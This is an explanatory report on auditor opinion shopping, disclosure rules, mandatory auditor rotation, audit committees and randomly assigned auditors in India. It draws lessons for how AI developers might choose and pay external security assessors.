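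A company's failure to explain why it dismissed its auditor is not a reliable sign of opinion shopping. Lennox found no significant correlation between a company's estimated motive to shop and whether it gave a reason for the dismissal. An investor who distrusted every company that gave no reason would therefore suspect many that were not opinion shopping.

Companies' explanations for changing auditors can be just as hard to interpret. In a US Government Accountability Office survey (*Q8. Which of the following reasons explain why you changed auditors?*), an estimated 40 per cent of companies that had changed auditors said they wanted a better working relationship with their auditor. Among large companies the figure was 67 per cent. A better working relationship could mean an auditor who returns calls or one who raises fewer objections.

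The Council asked the SEC to require a plain-English explanation of every auditor change. Grant Thornton was the only accounting firm openly calling for a similar rule, according to Compliance Week. In 1978, the SEC had listed objections to the idea, including that companies would use stock phrases such as "need a fresh look" and that fear of libel suits would discourage candour. Required explanations would at least commit a company to a reason that its former auditor could dispute. This helps less when the reason is subjective, such as poor service, which the auditor would struggle to disprove.

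Companies and auditors sometimes disagree about who ended the relationship. Lennox excluded cases in which one called the change a dismissal and the other a resignation. Companies may also ask their auditors to resign, so some dismissals may appear as resignations. This could mislead investors about a large share of changes, since about 40 per cent of the switches between 2003 and 2005 followed a resignation, according to Accounting Today's *Glass Lewis Makes Case for Upping Auditor-Swap Disclosures*.

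### Why shopping continues despite disclosure

Lennox expected the strict US disclosure rules to make opinion shopping less likely than in Britain, yet attributed 17 per cent of US auditor dismissals to it. The rules may still have had some effect, because the figure might have been higher without them. A proper test would compare similar companies with and without a duty to disclose, but the British and American estimates come from countries that differ in many other ways.

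The rule does not cover opinion shopping without a change of audit firm. A company files nothing if its auditor gives in to a threat, if it keeps a lenient auditor, or if it gets a more agreeable partner or office within the same firm. Disclosure may help a lenient auditor keep the client, since any change would attract attention.

Other disputes end before they meet the definition. In 1999 the software company Computer Associates dismissed Ernst & Young and told investors there had been no accounting disagreement and no reportable event. According to a New York Times article quoted in the Council's petition, the SEC and the Justice Department later pursued company officials and alleged that the company had dismissed Ernst & Young in retaliation for making it disclose details of top executives' pay. The article suggested that the original filing may have complied with the rules, because the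 company had disclosed the pay details and no dispute remained.

That explanation is incomplete, because the 1988 text also covers settled disagreements. The filing could have complied if the argument never reached senior decision-makers, or if Ernst & Young would not have mentioned it in its audit report. An outsider would have found it almost impossible to check either point. A company can thus accept its auditor's demand, dismiss the auditor for making it, and perhaps report nothing, while the next auditor may still understand that making such demands risks dismissal.

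Former auditors do not always correct the record. The SEC suggested in 1985 that some accountants rationalise the loss of a client, partly to avoid ill will. An auditor may persuade itself that it lost the client over fees when the cause was an accounting dispute. A study cited by Rietberg found that 14 per cent of auditor changes followed a disclosed disagreement. Given these incentives, the share would probably be higher if it included undisclosed disagreements.

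Rietberg objected more fundamentally that disclosure draws attention to a dispute without settling it. He feared that companies and auditors would avoid calling anything a disagreement if investors considered disagreements shameful. He proposed centres under SEC supervision to help identify the right accounting treatment, so that a company would gain nothing by seeking another audit firm's opinion. These centres would be better suited to disputes over accounting rules than to judgments about whether a company will survive the year, which may have no correct answer when the auditor signs.

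### What disclosure depends on

The US rule is partly effective because outsiders can see every reported change, the law defines what counts as a change, and the former auditor can comment. The public record lets investors and researchers compare companies. Audit Analytics' *Understanding the Auditor Changes database* describes a database of every change reported to the SEC since 2000, which users can search for changes linked to accounting problems, restatements or SEC investigations.

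The definition works partly because company audits are compulsory and recur every year. If an auditor leaves, the company has to find another, so the change is obvious. A voluntary security assessment need not be followed by another, or even have a fixed end. A developer that dislikes a draft could stop the work, describe it as preliminary advice and hire someone else months later. A disclosure rule would have to specify which of these steps counts as a change of assessor.

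A confidentiality agreement can prevent the former assessor from writing a public letter or answering its successor's questions. If the agreement also covers the existence of the engagement, the change can't appear in a public record, and the successor may not know there was a former assessor. Company auditors also owe their clients confidentiality, but they can speak because the SEC requires the company to request the letter and to disclose any limits on what its former auditor may tell the next one. An AI developer's former assessor would need a similar exception, written into its contract or imposed by law.

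## Does mandatory rotation of auditors help?

Mandatory rotation stops a company from keeping a lenient auditor indefinitely, but nobody has shown that it reduces opinion shopping overall. Evidence from Italy suggests that a forced change raises costs and makes the accounts less reliable for a few years. Rotation also requires several qualified firms that are free to take the work, so it may not be possible in a field with only a handful of assessors.

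### The European Union's ten-year limit

The best-known rotation rule is Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), which applies to "public-interest entities", chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers. Such a company must appoint its audit firm for at least one year and may renew the appointment for up to ten years in total. The firm and the other members of its network in the EU then may not audit the company for four years. A shorter break doesn't restart the ten-year count, according to guidelines from the Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB), which brings together national audit regulators.

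Each country can set a lower limit or require a first appointment of more than one year. It can also let a company keep its auditor for up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender when the original limit expires, or up to 24 if it then appoints at least two firms to produce a joint report. Shareholders must approve either extension. In exceptional cases the national regulator may allow up to two more years.

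| Country | Basic limit | With a public tender | With a joint audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 10 years | 20 years | 24 years |
| Belgium | 9 years | 18 years | 24 years |
| Luxembourg | 10 years | 20 years | no extension |
| Ireland | 10 years | no extension | no extension |
| Italy | 9 years | no extension | no extension |

These examples come from the *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), which Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics wrote for the European Commission. It counted 17 different sets of rules in 28 countries. *Mandatory rotation of auditors* (2022), by the accounting profession's European body, Accountancy Europe, counted 13 in 30 countries without comparing minimum terms. The basic limit is usually ten years, but a Finnish company can keep the same audit firm for more than twice as long.

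The European Commission has shown little interest in changing these limits. In *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque* (2025), the EU's financial services commissioner saw no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the audit rules. According to Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee*, a consultation in April 2026 concerned how national regulators supervise auditors and might lead to a proposal on supervision. The Commission's proposal to simplify sustainability reporting would amend the Regulation's companion law, the Audit Directive, but does not list the Regulation among the laws to change.

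### How an end date could make auditors stricter

The Regulation's stated reason for the limit is the "familiarity threat". An auditor who has worked with the same managers for many years may trust them too much or be reluctant to question what it accepted long ago. Suppose an auditor finds 80 per cent of serious flaws in its first year and never re-examines what it has accepted. A successor of equal ability, whose mistakes are independent, would find 80 per cent of the flaws the first auditor missed. *Empirical evidence* (Pettinicchio, 2020) suggests that the outgoing auditor may also become more critical. This may be because a competitor will soon examine the same accounts. Article 18 of the Regulation makes this effect more likely by giving the new auditor access to its predecessor's detailed reports to the audit committee.

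An end date also limits the quasi-rent that a client can threaten to take away. In the earlier example, the auditor earned $10,000 a year above its costs after the first audit. With a ten-year limit, it has $90,000 in future earnings from that client at stake when it signs its first opinion, $50,000 when it signs the fifth and nothing when it signs the tenth.

However, the limit also shrinks the quasi-rents from the auditor's other clients, which in DeAngelo's theory serve as collateral for its honesty. If a firm has fifty otherwise equal clients, five in each year of a ten-year term, a first-year client accounts for 4 per cent of the firm's total quasi-rents, compared with 2 per cent if all fifty relationships were equally valuable. The chance of discovery needed to deter the firm from signing a bad opinion therefore doubles for its newest clients and falls to zero for those in their last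 year. If the theory is right, rotation makes auditors less independent at the start of an engagement and more independent at the end.

### An innocent occasion to shop

According to Choi and colleagues, the European Commission in 2010 and the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2011 discussed mandatory rotation as a way to prevent opinion shopping. Rotation limits one form of the practice, because a company can no longer keep a lenient auditor indefinitely. But it also forces every company to change auditors periodically, and a company can use the change to pick a lenient auditor without having to explain why it left the last one.

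Forced changes also make opinion shopping harder to notice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies change auditors in a normal year, 10 of them to shop for an opinion. An investor who hears of a change can put the chance of shopping at 20 per cent. A ten-year limit might add about 100 routine changes a year, which would reduce that chance to about 7 per cent. The share price would then probably fall less after each announcement, which would weaken Teoh's argument that investors' suspicions deter shopping.

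Companies could be required to state how long the previous auditor had served and whether it left because it had reached the term limit. Investors could then distinguish early departures from required ones, but they still couldn't tell whether a company had used a required change to find a more lenient firm.

A stronger reply combines rotation with limits on early dismissal. Choi and colleagues mention mandatory retention, a duty to keep an auditor for a set period, alongside mandatory rotation. In the earlier example of three honest assessors, a deficient company had a 50 per cent chance of a wrong pass with the lenient one and 5 per cent with either of the others. Under the EU's limits, it could use the lenient assessor for ten years, switch to a strict one for the four years of the ban, and then return. Its average chance of a wrong pass would be about 37 per cent. If it had to keep each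 assessor for the full ten years, the average would fall to about 28 per cent.

This protection disappears if there are two lenient assessors, because the company can keep alternating between them and never face a stricter opinion.

The EU's Audit Directive already lets a company dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement over accounting. But a company that appoints its auditor for one year at a time can decline to renew the appointment. Longer fixed terms close this gap. Milieu et al. report that France requires a first appointment of six years and Italy a single term of nine. Long terms may also leave a company stuck for years with an auditor that does poor work.

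### What Italy's long experience shows

Italy has required listed companies to rotate audit firms since 1975, according to *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (Corbella, Florio and colleagues, 2012). Under the version of the rule that most researchers have studied, a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice.

Cameran, Francis and colleagues found in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation* (2015) that new auditors charged 16 per cent less than normal in their first year but worked 17 per cent more hours, which implies that they earned about 28 per cent less per hour. Later fees were abnormally high and more than made up for the discount. This pattern resembles the low-balling in DeAngelo's theory, and fixing an end date for the auditor's term had evidently not removed the incentive for it.

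The same researchers found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a rotation than later in the engagement. Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* describes earlier research at Bocconi University in Milan, which found that the stock market regulator was more likely to caution an audit firm in its first year with a company than in any other year. Lennox's research on British bankruptcies also suggests that audit quality is lower early in an engagement.

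Rotation increases the share of companies in this early period. If every Italian company kept its auditor for the full nine years, a third of them would be in their first three years at any time. If they kept their auditors for 20 years instead, the share would be 15 per cent.

Another Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), is more encouraging. The researchers expected an auditor to be more lenient in its first two terms, when it hoped to be reappointed, than in its third, when it could not be. They treated cautious accounting by the company as a sign of audit quality. According to Bocconi University's summary of the study, quality was best in the last term.

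Both findings fit with audits improving over time, but whether rotation helps depends on why they improve. If auditors improve because they learn about the client, rotation throws that knowledge away. If they improve because they can no longer be reappointed, the limit on their tenure is causing the improvement, and a single term without renewals might bring it forward. A sudden improvement at the start of the third term would favour the second explanation, while a gradual one would favour the first. Neither study shows how strict the same auditors would have been without a rotation rule, because both compare early and late years under rotation.

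### The Spanish rule that nobody applied

Spain introduced a nine-year limit on audit firms' tenure in 1988 and repealed it in 1995, before any firm could have served nine years under the law. *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain* (Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2007), which examined parliamentary hearings and newspapers, found that Spain had never forced an audit firm to rotate. It also found that lawmakers made no evident reference to Spanish auditing experience when they removed the rule. Opponents of rotation in other countries often cited the repeal as proof that rotation had failed, while Spanish politicians were debating whether to bring it back.

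*Does mandatory audit firms rotation enhance auditor independence* (Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera, 2009) compared audit reports on distressed Spanish companies before and after Spain repealed its rotation rule. It found no evidence that auditors had been more willing to issue going-concern opinions while the rule was in force. This counts slightly against the idea that auditors become stricter just because they expect to be replaced, although they may not have believed that Spain would enforce the rule. The study can't show what happens after a forced change of auditor, because none had taken place.

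### The European experience since 2016

The EU's limits have applied since June 2016, with transitional periods that let many companies delay their first rotation. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, by Basioudis, Cuellar-Fernández and Garcia Lacalle, covers listed companies in Spain from 2011 to 2018. The new rules led to many more changes of audit firm. Incoming firms gave significant discounts before and after the reform, and after it they gave them for both forced and voluntary changes. Companies also bought fewer other services from their auditors, but the reform had restricted those services directly, so rotation may not be the cause.

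Milieu and its co-authors surveyed audit committee members across Europe in 2021 and 2022. Of the 137 who answered, 44 thought rotation had improved audit quality, 77 saw no change and two thought it had made quality worse. Forty-nine thought the wider reform had made auditors more independent, but most of them credited the limits on auditors' other services, and only 11 gave rotation as the main reason. Albuquerque's statement that stakeholders thought the rules had improved quality, independence and competition is a generous reading of this survey, in which "no change" was the most common answer on all three. Audit committee members also help to choose auditors, so they are not neutral judges.

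The reform did little to spread the work among more firms. In a sample of 2,782 companies that had a single auditor in 2015 and a single auditor in 2018, 549 had changed firm. Of the 463 that left one of the four largest firms, 360 went to another of the four and 103 went to smaller firms. Another 86 companies moved from smaller firms to the four largest, so the smaller firms had a net gain of 17 clients. Many companies had not yet reached the limit on how long they could keep an auditor, so these figures may understate the eventual effect.

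None of this research measured whether companies used forced changes to find lenient auditors. The EU rule could help answer this, because it creates changes not caused by a dispute over the accounts. If accounting estimates became more flattering after voluntary changes but not after forced ones, there would be stronger evidence of opinion shopping. If they became more flattering by the same amount after both, either new auditors are generally easier to persuade or companies shop whenever they have to choose an auditor.

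### Why the United States dropped the idea

In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board asked for comments on mandatory rotation. Its inspectors kept finding audits in which the auditor had not been sceptical enough of management, and the board wondered whether limiting how long an auditor could keep a client would help. Companies and audit firms mostly objected, citing the cost and the loss of knowledge. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid the board from requiring rotation. The bill did not become law, but the board abandoned the project.

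The board also lacked convincing evidence. *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015), a review published after the debate, concluded that research had not proved that the benefits outweighed the costs. That is a reason to be cautious about imposing rotation, but much of the research compared voluntary changes or auditors at different stages of an engagement, which is a weak test of a rule that would force everyone to change.

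### Changing the partner instead of the firm

The United States kept a rule that the lead partner on an audit must step down after five years and stay away for another five, but the firm can continue. The EU requires both partners and firms to rotate. Key audit partners must leave after seven years and stay away for three, and firms must also replace other senior staff gradually so that the whole team doesn't leave at once.

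Changing the partner brings in someone who did not make the earlier judgments, while the firm keeps its records and most of the staff who know the client. Partner rotation also works in a market with very few firms. However, the firm still has the same future fees at stake, and the new partner works for that firm. A client may also influence who takes over, as the Chinese evidence on partner changes suggests. Pettinicchio notes that adding firm rotation to partner rotation may bring in fresh views more often but give auditors less reason to learn about a client they will soon lose.

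*Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* summarises research on Spain between 1998 and 2010, which concluded that rotating audit firms would probably be expensive and would not necessarily improve quality. Spain had no firm rotation rule in those years, so this conclusion is based on companies that changed auditors voluntarily.

### How many assessors rotation needs

Under the EU's limits, a company technically needs only two audit firms, because each can work for ten years while the other waits out its four-year ban. But the company would then have only one candidate at each change. A shorter term limit can rule out more firms at once. If the limit were three years, the ban would exclude both the departing firm and its predecessor, which left three years earlier. In general, the number of firms ruled out is the length of the ban divided by the term limit, rounded up.

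Conflicts of interest further reduce the choice of auditors. Milieu and its co-authors found that companies in Finland and Ireland sometimes struggled to find two suitable audit firms, or even one. Some firms preferred to keep selling a company more profitable services that its auditor is not allowed to provide. Companies worried about business secrets often refused an audit team that also worked for a competitor, and at least one refused any firm that did. Of 83 companies that held a tender, five received only one bid.

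An AI developer might have similar concerns about an assessor that also examines its rivals. Suppose there are five developers, each with its own assessor, and none will share. One developer has reached a three-year limit and must change assessors. Two of the other assessors cannot take the job because they helped to design that developer's defences.

| Conditions | Assessors ruled out | Total needed for one candidate | Total needed for three candidates |
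|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year limit, four-year ban | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Three-year limit, four-year ban | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Three-year limit, and two assessors have conflicts | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| The same, and four more work for rivals | 8 | 9 | 11 |

The last row assumes that no assessor is ruled out for two reasons. If the previous assessor and the two with conflicts all now work for rivals, only five are ruled out, and the totals fall to six and eight. A one-year limit would greatly reduce clients' leverage over their assessors, but it would raise the totals in the last row to 11 and 13.

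Five assessors could be enough for the five developers if none had conflicts and all moved to the next developer at the same time. Each developer would have to accept an assessor that had just learned a rival's secrets. Someone would also have to organise the moves, so the developers would no longer choose their assessors.

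## Does it help when an audit committee chooses the auditor?

An independent audit committee seems to somewhat protect an auditor who issues a warning, but opinion shopping has continued in the United States since a reform put committees in charge of choosing the auditor. The best evidence of protection comes from before the reform, when companies had more freedom to decide how independent their committees would be.

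### What Section 301 requires

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, now part of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. The committee resolves disagreements between the auditor and management over the accounts. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which decides how much money the company must provide for the audit.

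The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the rule that put Section 301 into effect, explains that the committee also has the power to dismiss the auditor because an auditor who regards management as its employer may have little incentive to raise concerns. The auditor's quasi-rent is unchanged, but managers alone can no longer take it away. By the logic of Lee and Gu's model, this should help if the committee wants honest accounts.

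Every committee member must be an independent director. A member may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company, or be affiliated with it in other ways. The SEC extended the ban to fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or investment bank in which the member is a partner. It left most other business relationships to the stock exchanges' rules.

The Act also helps the committee notice opinion shopping. The auditor must tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management, what difference they would make and which one it prefers. If management later proposes a new auditor, the committee can check whether the old one had been resisting a treatment that management wanted.

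Stock exchanges enforce Section 301 by refusing to list companies that don't comply. The rule doesn't cover other companies that file accounts with the SEC, or AI developers without listed securities. It also applies only to accounting firms that do audit work, so even a listed developer could normally let its managers choose a security assessor.

### The European version

Under Article 16 of the European Union's Regulation 537/2014, the audit committee recommends an auditor and the shareholders decide. For a new appointment, the committee must name at least two candidates, give reasons for preferring one and state that no third party has influenced its recommendation. The board can propose a different firm that took part in the selection, but it must explain why to the shareholders.

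The company organises the selection and the committee is responsible for it. The company must tell bidders its criteria in advance, judge their proposals against those criteria and any published inspection findings about the bidders, and write a report for the committee to approve. Under the CEAOB's guidelines (2021), the criteria should not change once the selection has begun and fees should not be given undue weight.

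A company would struggle to defend leniency as a selection criterion, but it could disguise leniency as another criterion, such as ease of communication with the company. The CEAOB suggests that criterion alongside independence and professional scepticism. The company may also negotiate directly with bidders, which gives it a chance to learn how they would treat a disputed item.

Article 16 does little to stop a company from keeping a lenient auditor. If the company used the selection procedure for the first appointment, the audit committee can recommend renewals within the normal ten-year limit without naming a second candidate. Smaller listed companies don't have to use the selection procedure. A company has to show that its selection was fair only if its national regulator asks, and the CEAOB notes that each country decides how to punish breaches.

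If an auditor is dismissed or resigns before its term ends, the EU's Audit Directive requires the company and the auditor to inform the regulator and explain why (chapter *Appointment and Dismissal*).

### Auditors who had just issued a warning

Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, studied companies that received new going-concern reports from the six largest US audit firms between 1988 and 1999. Companies were less likely to dismiss their auditor if the audit committee was more independent, had more expertise in corporate governance and owned less of the company's stock. The link with independence grew stronger over the period.

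The finding about stock makes sense because a director who owns many shares has a personal reason to resent such a report. Shares may align a director's interests with those of other current shareholders, but they don't necessarily make the director more likely to protect the auditor.

Carcello and Neal's sample left out auditors who had given in to pressure and issued a clean opinion. In an earlier study, which Lennox reviews, they found that auditors of distressed companies issued going-concern opinions more often when committee members were independent of management. From the two studies, they concluded that when directors with ties to the company dominate the committee, managers can often pressure the auditor into issuing a clean report, or dismiss the auditor for refusing.

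### Did the committees object or stay out of it?

Lennox checked whether the notices the companies had filed reported audit committee approval of the 828 dismissals described earlier. In 684 of these cases, the company had an audit committee.

| Type of dismissal | Number | Committee approved | No recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as opinion shopping | 98 | 37 (38%) | 61 (62%) |
| Other | 586 | 379 (65%) | 207 (35%) |

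A missing approval can mean that the committee objected to the dismissal or that it never considered it. Suppose committees considered 90 per cent of the ordinary dismissals. They must then have approved 72 per cent of those to produce the figure in the table. If they also considered 90 per cent of the shopping dismissals, they approved only 42 per cent of the ones they considered. But if they considered just 53 per cent, they approved 72 per cent of those, the same rate as for ordinary dismissals, and were no stricter about shopping.

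To separate the two explanations, Lennox looked at how often the committees met. On average they held 0.45 more meetings in the year of a dismissal than in other years. The increase was 0.55 where the committee approved the dismissal and 0.26 where the notice recorded no approval. Some committees in the second group had therefore probably met to discuss the dismissal and declined to support it, while others had not been involved. Committees did not meet significantly less often when a dismissal looked like opinion shopping, which suggests that they were not avoiding these cases.

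Lennox then estimated both decisions together, using this relationship:

*chance of a recorded approval = chance that the committee takes part × chance that it approves if it takes part*

A committee's chance of taking part depended on how many meetings it was likely to hold, and its chance of approving a dismissal depended on how much the dismissal would improve the company's expected audit opinion. The estimates imply that a committee that took part would approve 72 per cent of dismissals that made no difference to the opinion, and 57 per cent of those that cut the risk of a modified opinion by 18 percentage points, the average for the shopping group. Committees that took part were therefore more reluctant to approve opinion shopping, but would still have approved a typical case more often than not.

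The separation is less secure than these figures suggest. Lennox predicted the number of meetings from company size alone and assumed that the prospect of a better opinion affects only approval. If committees avoided contentious dismissals, the model would count their absence as disapproval. There was no significant difference in meetings among the 517 cases with data, which is evidence against this, but committees at struggling companies may have met more often for other reasons.

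The sample also contains only dismissals that went ahead, including the 61 shopping cases without a recorded approval. Companies did not report proposals their committees blocked, so nobody can calculate from these data how much shopping the committees prevented.

### Why independent members leave

The average committee in Lennox's data had 2.84 members and lost 0.67 of them, nearly a quarter, in the year of the dismissal. Independent members were more likely to leave when the model predicted that the committee had disapproved. The link was not significant for members with ties to the company or for directors outside the committee. But only 28 per cent of members had ties, so the test was less likely to detect a link for them.

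Lennox inferred the disapproval from the expected improvement in the audit opinion rather than observing it. The result therefore shows that independent members left more often after dismissals that looked like opinion shopping, but not whether they had objected. Carcello and Neal also found higher turnover among independent members after companies dismissed their auditors. The two studies cover overlapping years, so they may partly reflect the same events.

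Companies did not say whether audit committee members had resigned or managers had forced them out. Members who resigned might have been protesting or trying to avoid blame. In either case, the company lost a director who might have objected the next time.

### The evidence since 2002

Section 301 should have made committees more powerful, and one later study is encouraging. *The role of audit committees in managing relationships with external auditors* used 2,393 observations from after the reform and found that stronger committees were less likely to dismiss their auditors and that fewer dismissals followed unfavourable opinions. Fewer dismissals are a good sign if the auditors are strict, but committees that keep lenient auditors also lower the number of dismissals.

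Unlike earlier research, *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* (Visvanathan, 2021) found no significant link between a committee's accounting expertise and auditor dismissals after going-concern reports. Expertise was associated with fewer false alarms, however. After the law required every listed company to have an independent committee, the remaining differences between committees may have been too small to affect dismissals.

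Choi and colleagues detected opinion shopping throughout 2004 to 2012, and according to the American Accounting Association, their research suggests that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has had little effect on it. Most listed companies had to comply with Section 301 of the act by October 2004, so the rule may have contributed to the fall in shopping that Chung and colleagues found between 2004 and 2006. But shopping later returned to its earlier level while the rule was still in force. Some of the shopping may have been by companies the rule didn't cover, since struggling companies can be delisted.

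### Do honest companies build stronger committees?

Managers who intend to mislead investors have little reason to want an independent committee. Lennox cites 2002 research by April Klein that found managers' economic incentives strongly influence a committee's independence. So companies with strong committees may treat auditors better because their managers are more honest.

Suppose 1,000 companies receive a new going-concern opinion and audit committees have no influence. Half the companies have candid managers, who dismiss the auditor 10 per cent of the time. The other half have managers who dislike warnings and dismiss the auditor 30 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the first half and 40 per cent of the second have independent committees, 17 per cent of companies with independent committees will dismiss their auditor, compared with 25 per cent of the others. A researcher who could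 not observe the managers' attitudes might attribute the difference to the committees.

This problem affects Carcello and Neal's results more than Lennox's comparison of approvals, which looks at what committees did. Lennox's data also show how easily it can arise. About 30 per cent of dismissals at companies with no known audit committee looked like shopping, compared with 14 per cent at companies with one, but the difference was no longer significant after Lennox controlled for company size.

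When a law requires every company to have an independent committee, researchers can compare the same companies before and after, which removes part of the problem. But Congress also created a new audit regulator and required auditors to report on internal controls in the same Act, so the effect of Section 301 is hard to isolate.

### What a committee needs to resist management

Formal independence is probably not enough. Lennox points out that a committee member may be a personal friend of the chief executive, which a company would not normally disclose. Enron did not disclose in its filings to shareholders that it had given money to organisations linked to two members of its audit committee. Lennox also cites a 1994 study in which Menon and Williams found that voluntarily formed audit committees met infrequently, and concluded that many existed for appearance.

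Managers can also influence an independent committee through what they tell it. The SEC acknowledged that the committee depends partly on information from management and the auditors, and therefore required a confidential channel for employees' concerns. The committee can also hire its own advisers at the company's expense. But Section 301 doesn't stop managers from drawing up the shortlist of audit firms or recommending one, and directors who meet a few times a year may have little basis for disagreeing.

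Expertise matters most when the committee has to judge a dispute between the auditor and management. A committee that understands the accounting can tell whether the auditor is being too strict or the manager wants flattering figures. For a security assessment, its members would need to know enough about security to tell whether an assessor's objection concerned a serious weakness or a technicality.

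The committee also needs the power to block a change. Otherwise, its objection may only appear in a filing after the auditor has gone. A member who blocks a change may still lose their seat soon afterward, and requiring an explanation when members leave the committee would make such retaliation riskier. Because dismissals motivated by opinion shopping tend to come late in the year, Lennox also suggested banning changes of auditor late in the year. The ban would need an exception for auditors who resign.

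Investors learned more from a public record of the committee's approval in the 1990s than they do now. Today the committee of a listed company chooses the auditor itself, so we can expect nearly every record to show approval. Investors would learn more from individual votes, the names of rejected candidates and the reasons for the choice. The record should also include decisions to keep an auditor, since US filings in Lennox's period gave the committee's view only when a company changed auditors.

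### Whose interests the committee serves

Shareholders elect the board, and the SEC justified the committee's role as a way to align the auditor's interests with those of shareholders. This suits an audit of company accounts fairly well, because shareholders are among the main people whom false accounts harm. It is less suitable for an assessment of an AI developer's security, because a thief may use stolen model weights to harm people who own no shares in the developer.

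Suppose a strict assessor would require extra protection that costs the developer $100 million and reduces the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and outsiders $10 billion. The protection is therefore worth $50 million to shareholders, but $550 million to shareholders and outsiders combined. Even an independent, expert committee that was entirely loyal to shareholders would have a reason to hire a more lenient assessor. If the developer had to compensate outsiders in full, the same committee would have a reason to hire the strict one.

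## What happens when someone else assigns and pays the assessor?

In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors filed far fewer false reports when researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their work. South Korea assigns auditors to listed companies for three years in every nine, and studies disagree about whether audits there have improved. Stopping clients from choosing their auditors may achieve little unless someone else also controls the fee and checks the results.

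### How factories in Gujarat bought clean reports

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain that each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to both the factory and the regulator.

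The system already had some of the usual safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The price of an audit helps to explain why. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers for one of the experiment's funders, adds that many auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate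 reports at a profit. Competition for clients had probably left the market to the more lenient auditors.

### The experiment and its results

The sample contained 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
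- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. This covered a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

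Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely put a factory below the legal limit. For particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit when 59 per cent did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research centre that helped to run the experiment. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent.

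Auditors who misreported tended to choose a figure just below the limit. The next table shows the share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| Audit system | In auditors' reports | In repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned and paid the auditor | 39% | 14% |

The assigned auditors were still reporting too many narrow passes, so the reform reduced the bias without removing it.

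Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully where the researchers had assigned them than where factories had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing lenient auditors with strict ones. Leniency in Gujarat was largely a response to how auditors were hired and paid.

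Average pollution also fell at factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for readings far above the limit. More accurate reports probably would not have changed these factories' behaviour if nobody with the power to punish them had read the reports.

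About 30 per cent of factories filed no audit in a typical year, and the new system made no significant difference. Some were probably exempt, but others seem to have risked a penalty. A client that can't choose its auditor may still be able to avoid the audit, and avoiding it would be easier if it were voluntary.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which change made auditors more accurate, because every factory under the new system got all the changes at once. Random assignment prevented factories from dismissing an auditor for an unwelcome report. But assigned auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, so some may have become more accurate simply because they could afford to take the measurements.

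Duflo and her co-authors argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would win clients even with some repeat checks. If auditors were randomly assigned at the old price, their fees would not cover the cost of the work, and raising the fees without adding checks would still allow side payments. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test any of these partial reforms.

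Accuracy pay began only in the second year, and some auditors had been checked more than others, which provides some separate evidence about the effect of each measure. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* concludes that accuracy pay and the checks each seemed to help. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign accuracy pay at random, and auditors in the second year also had more experience of the scheme.

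The researchers also tested extra inspections by the regulator. In their preliminary analysis, inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year per factory and pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error for that estimate runs from a fall of about 0.26 to a rise of about 0.06. Because this range includes the effect of the audits, these results do not show that independent audits work better than inspections.

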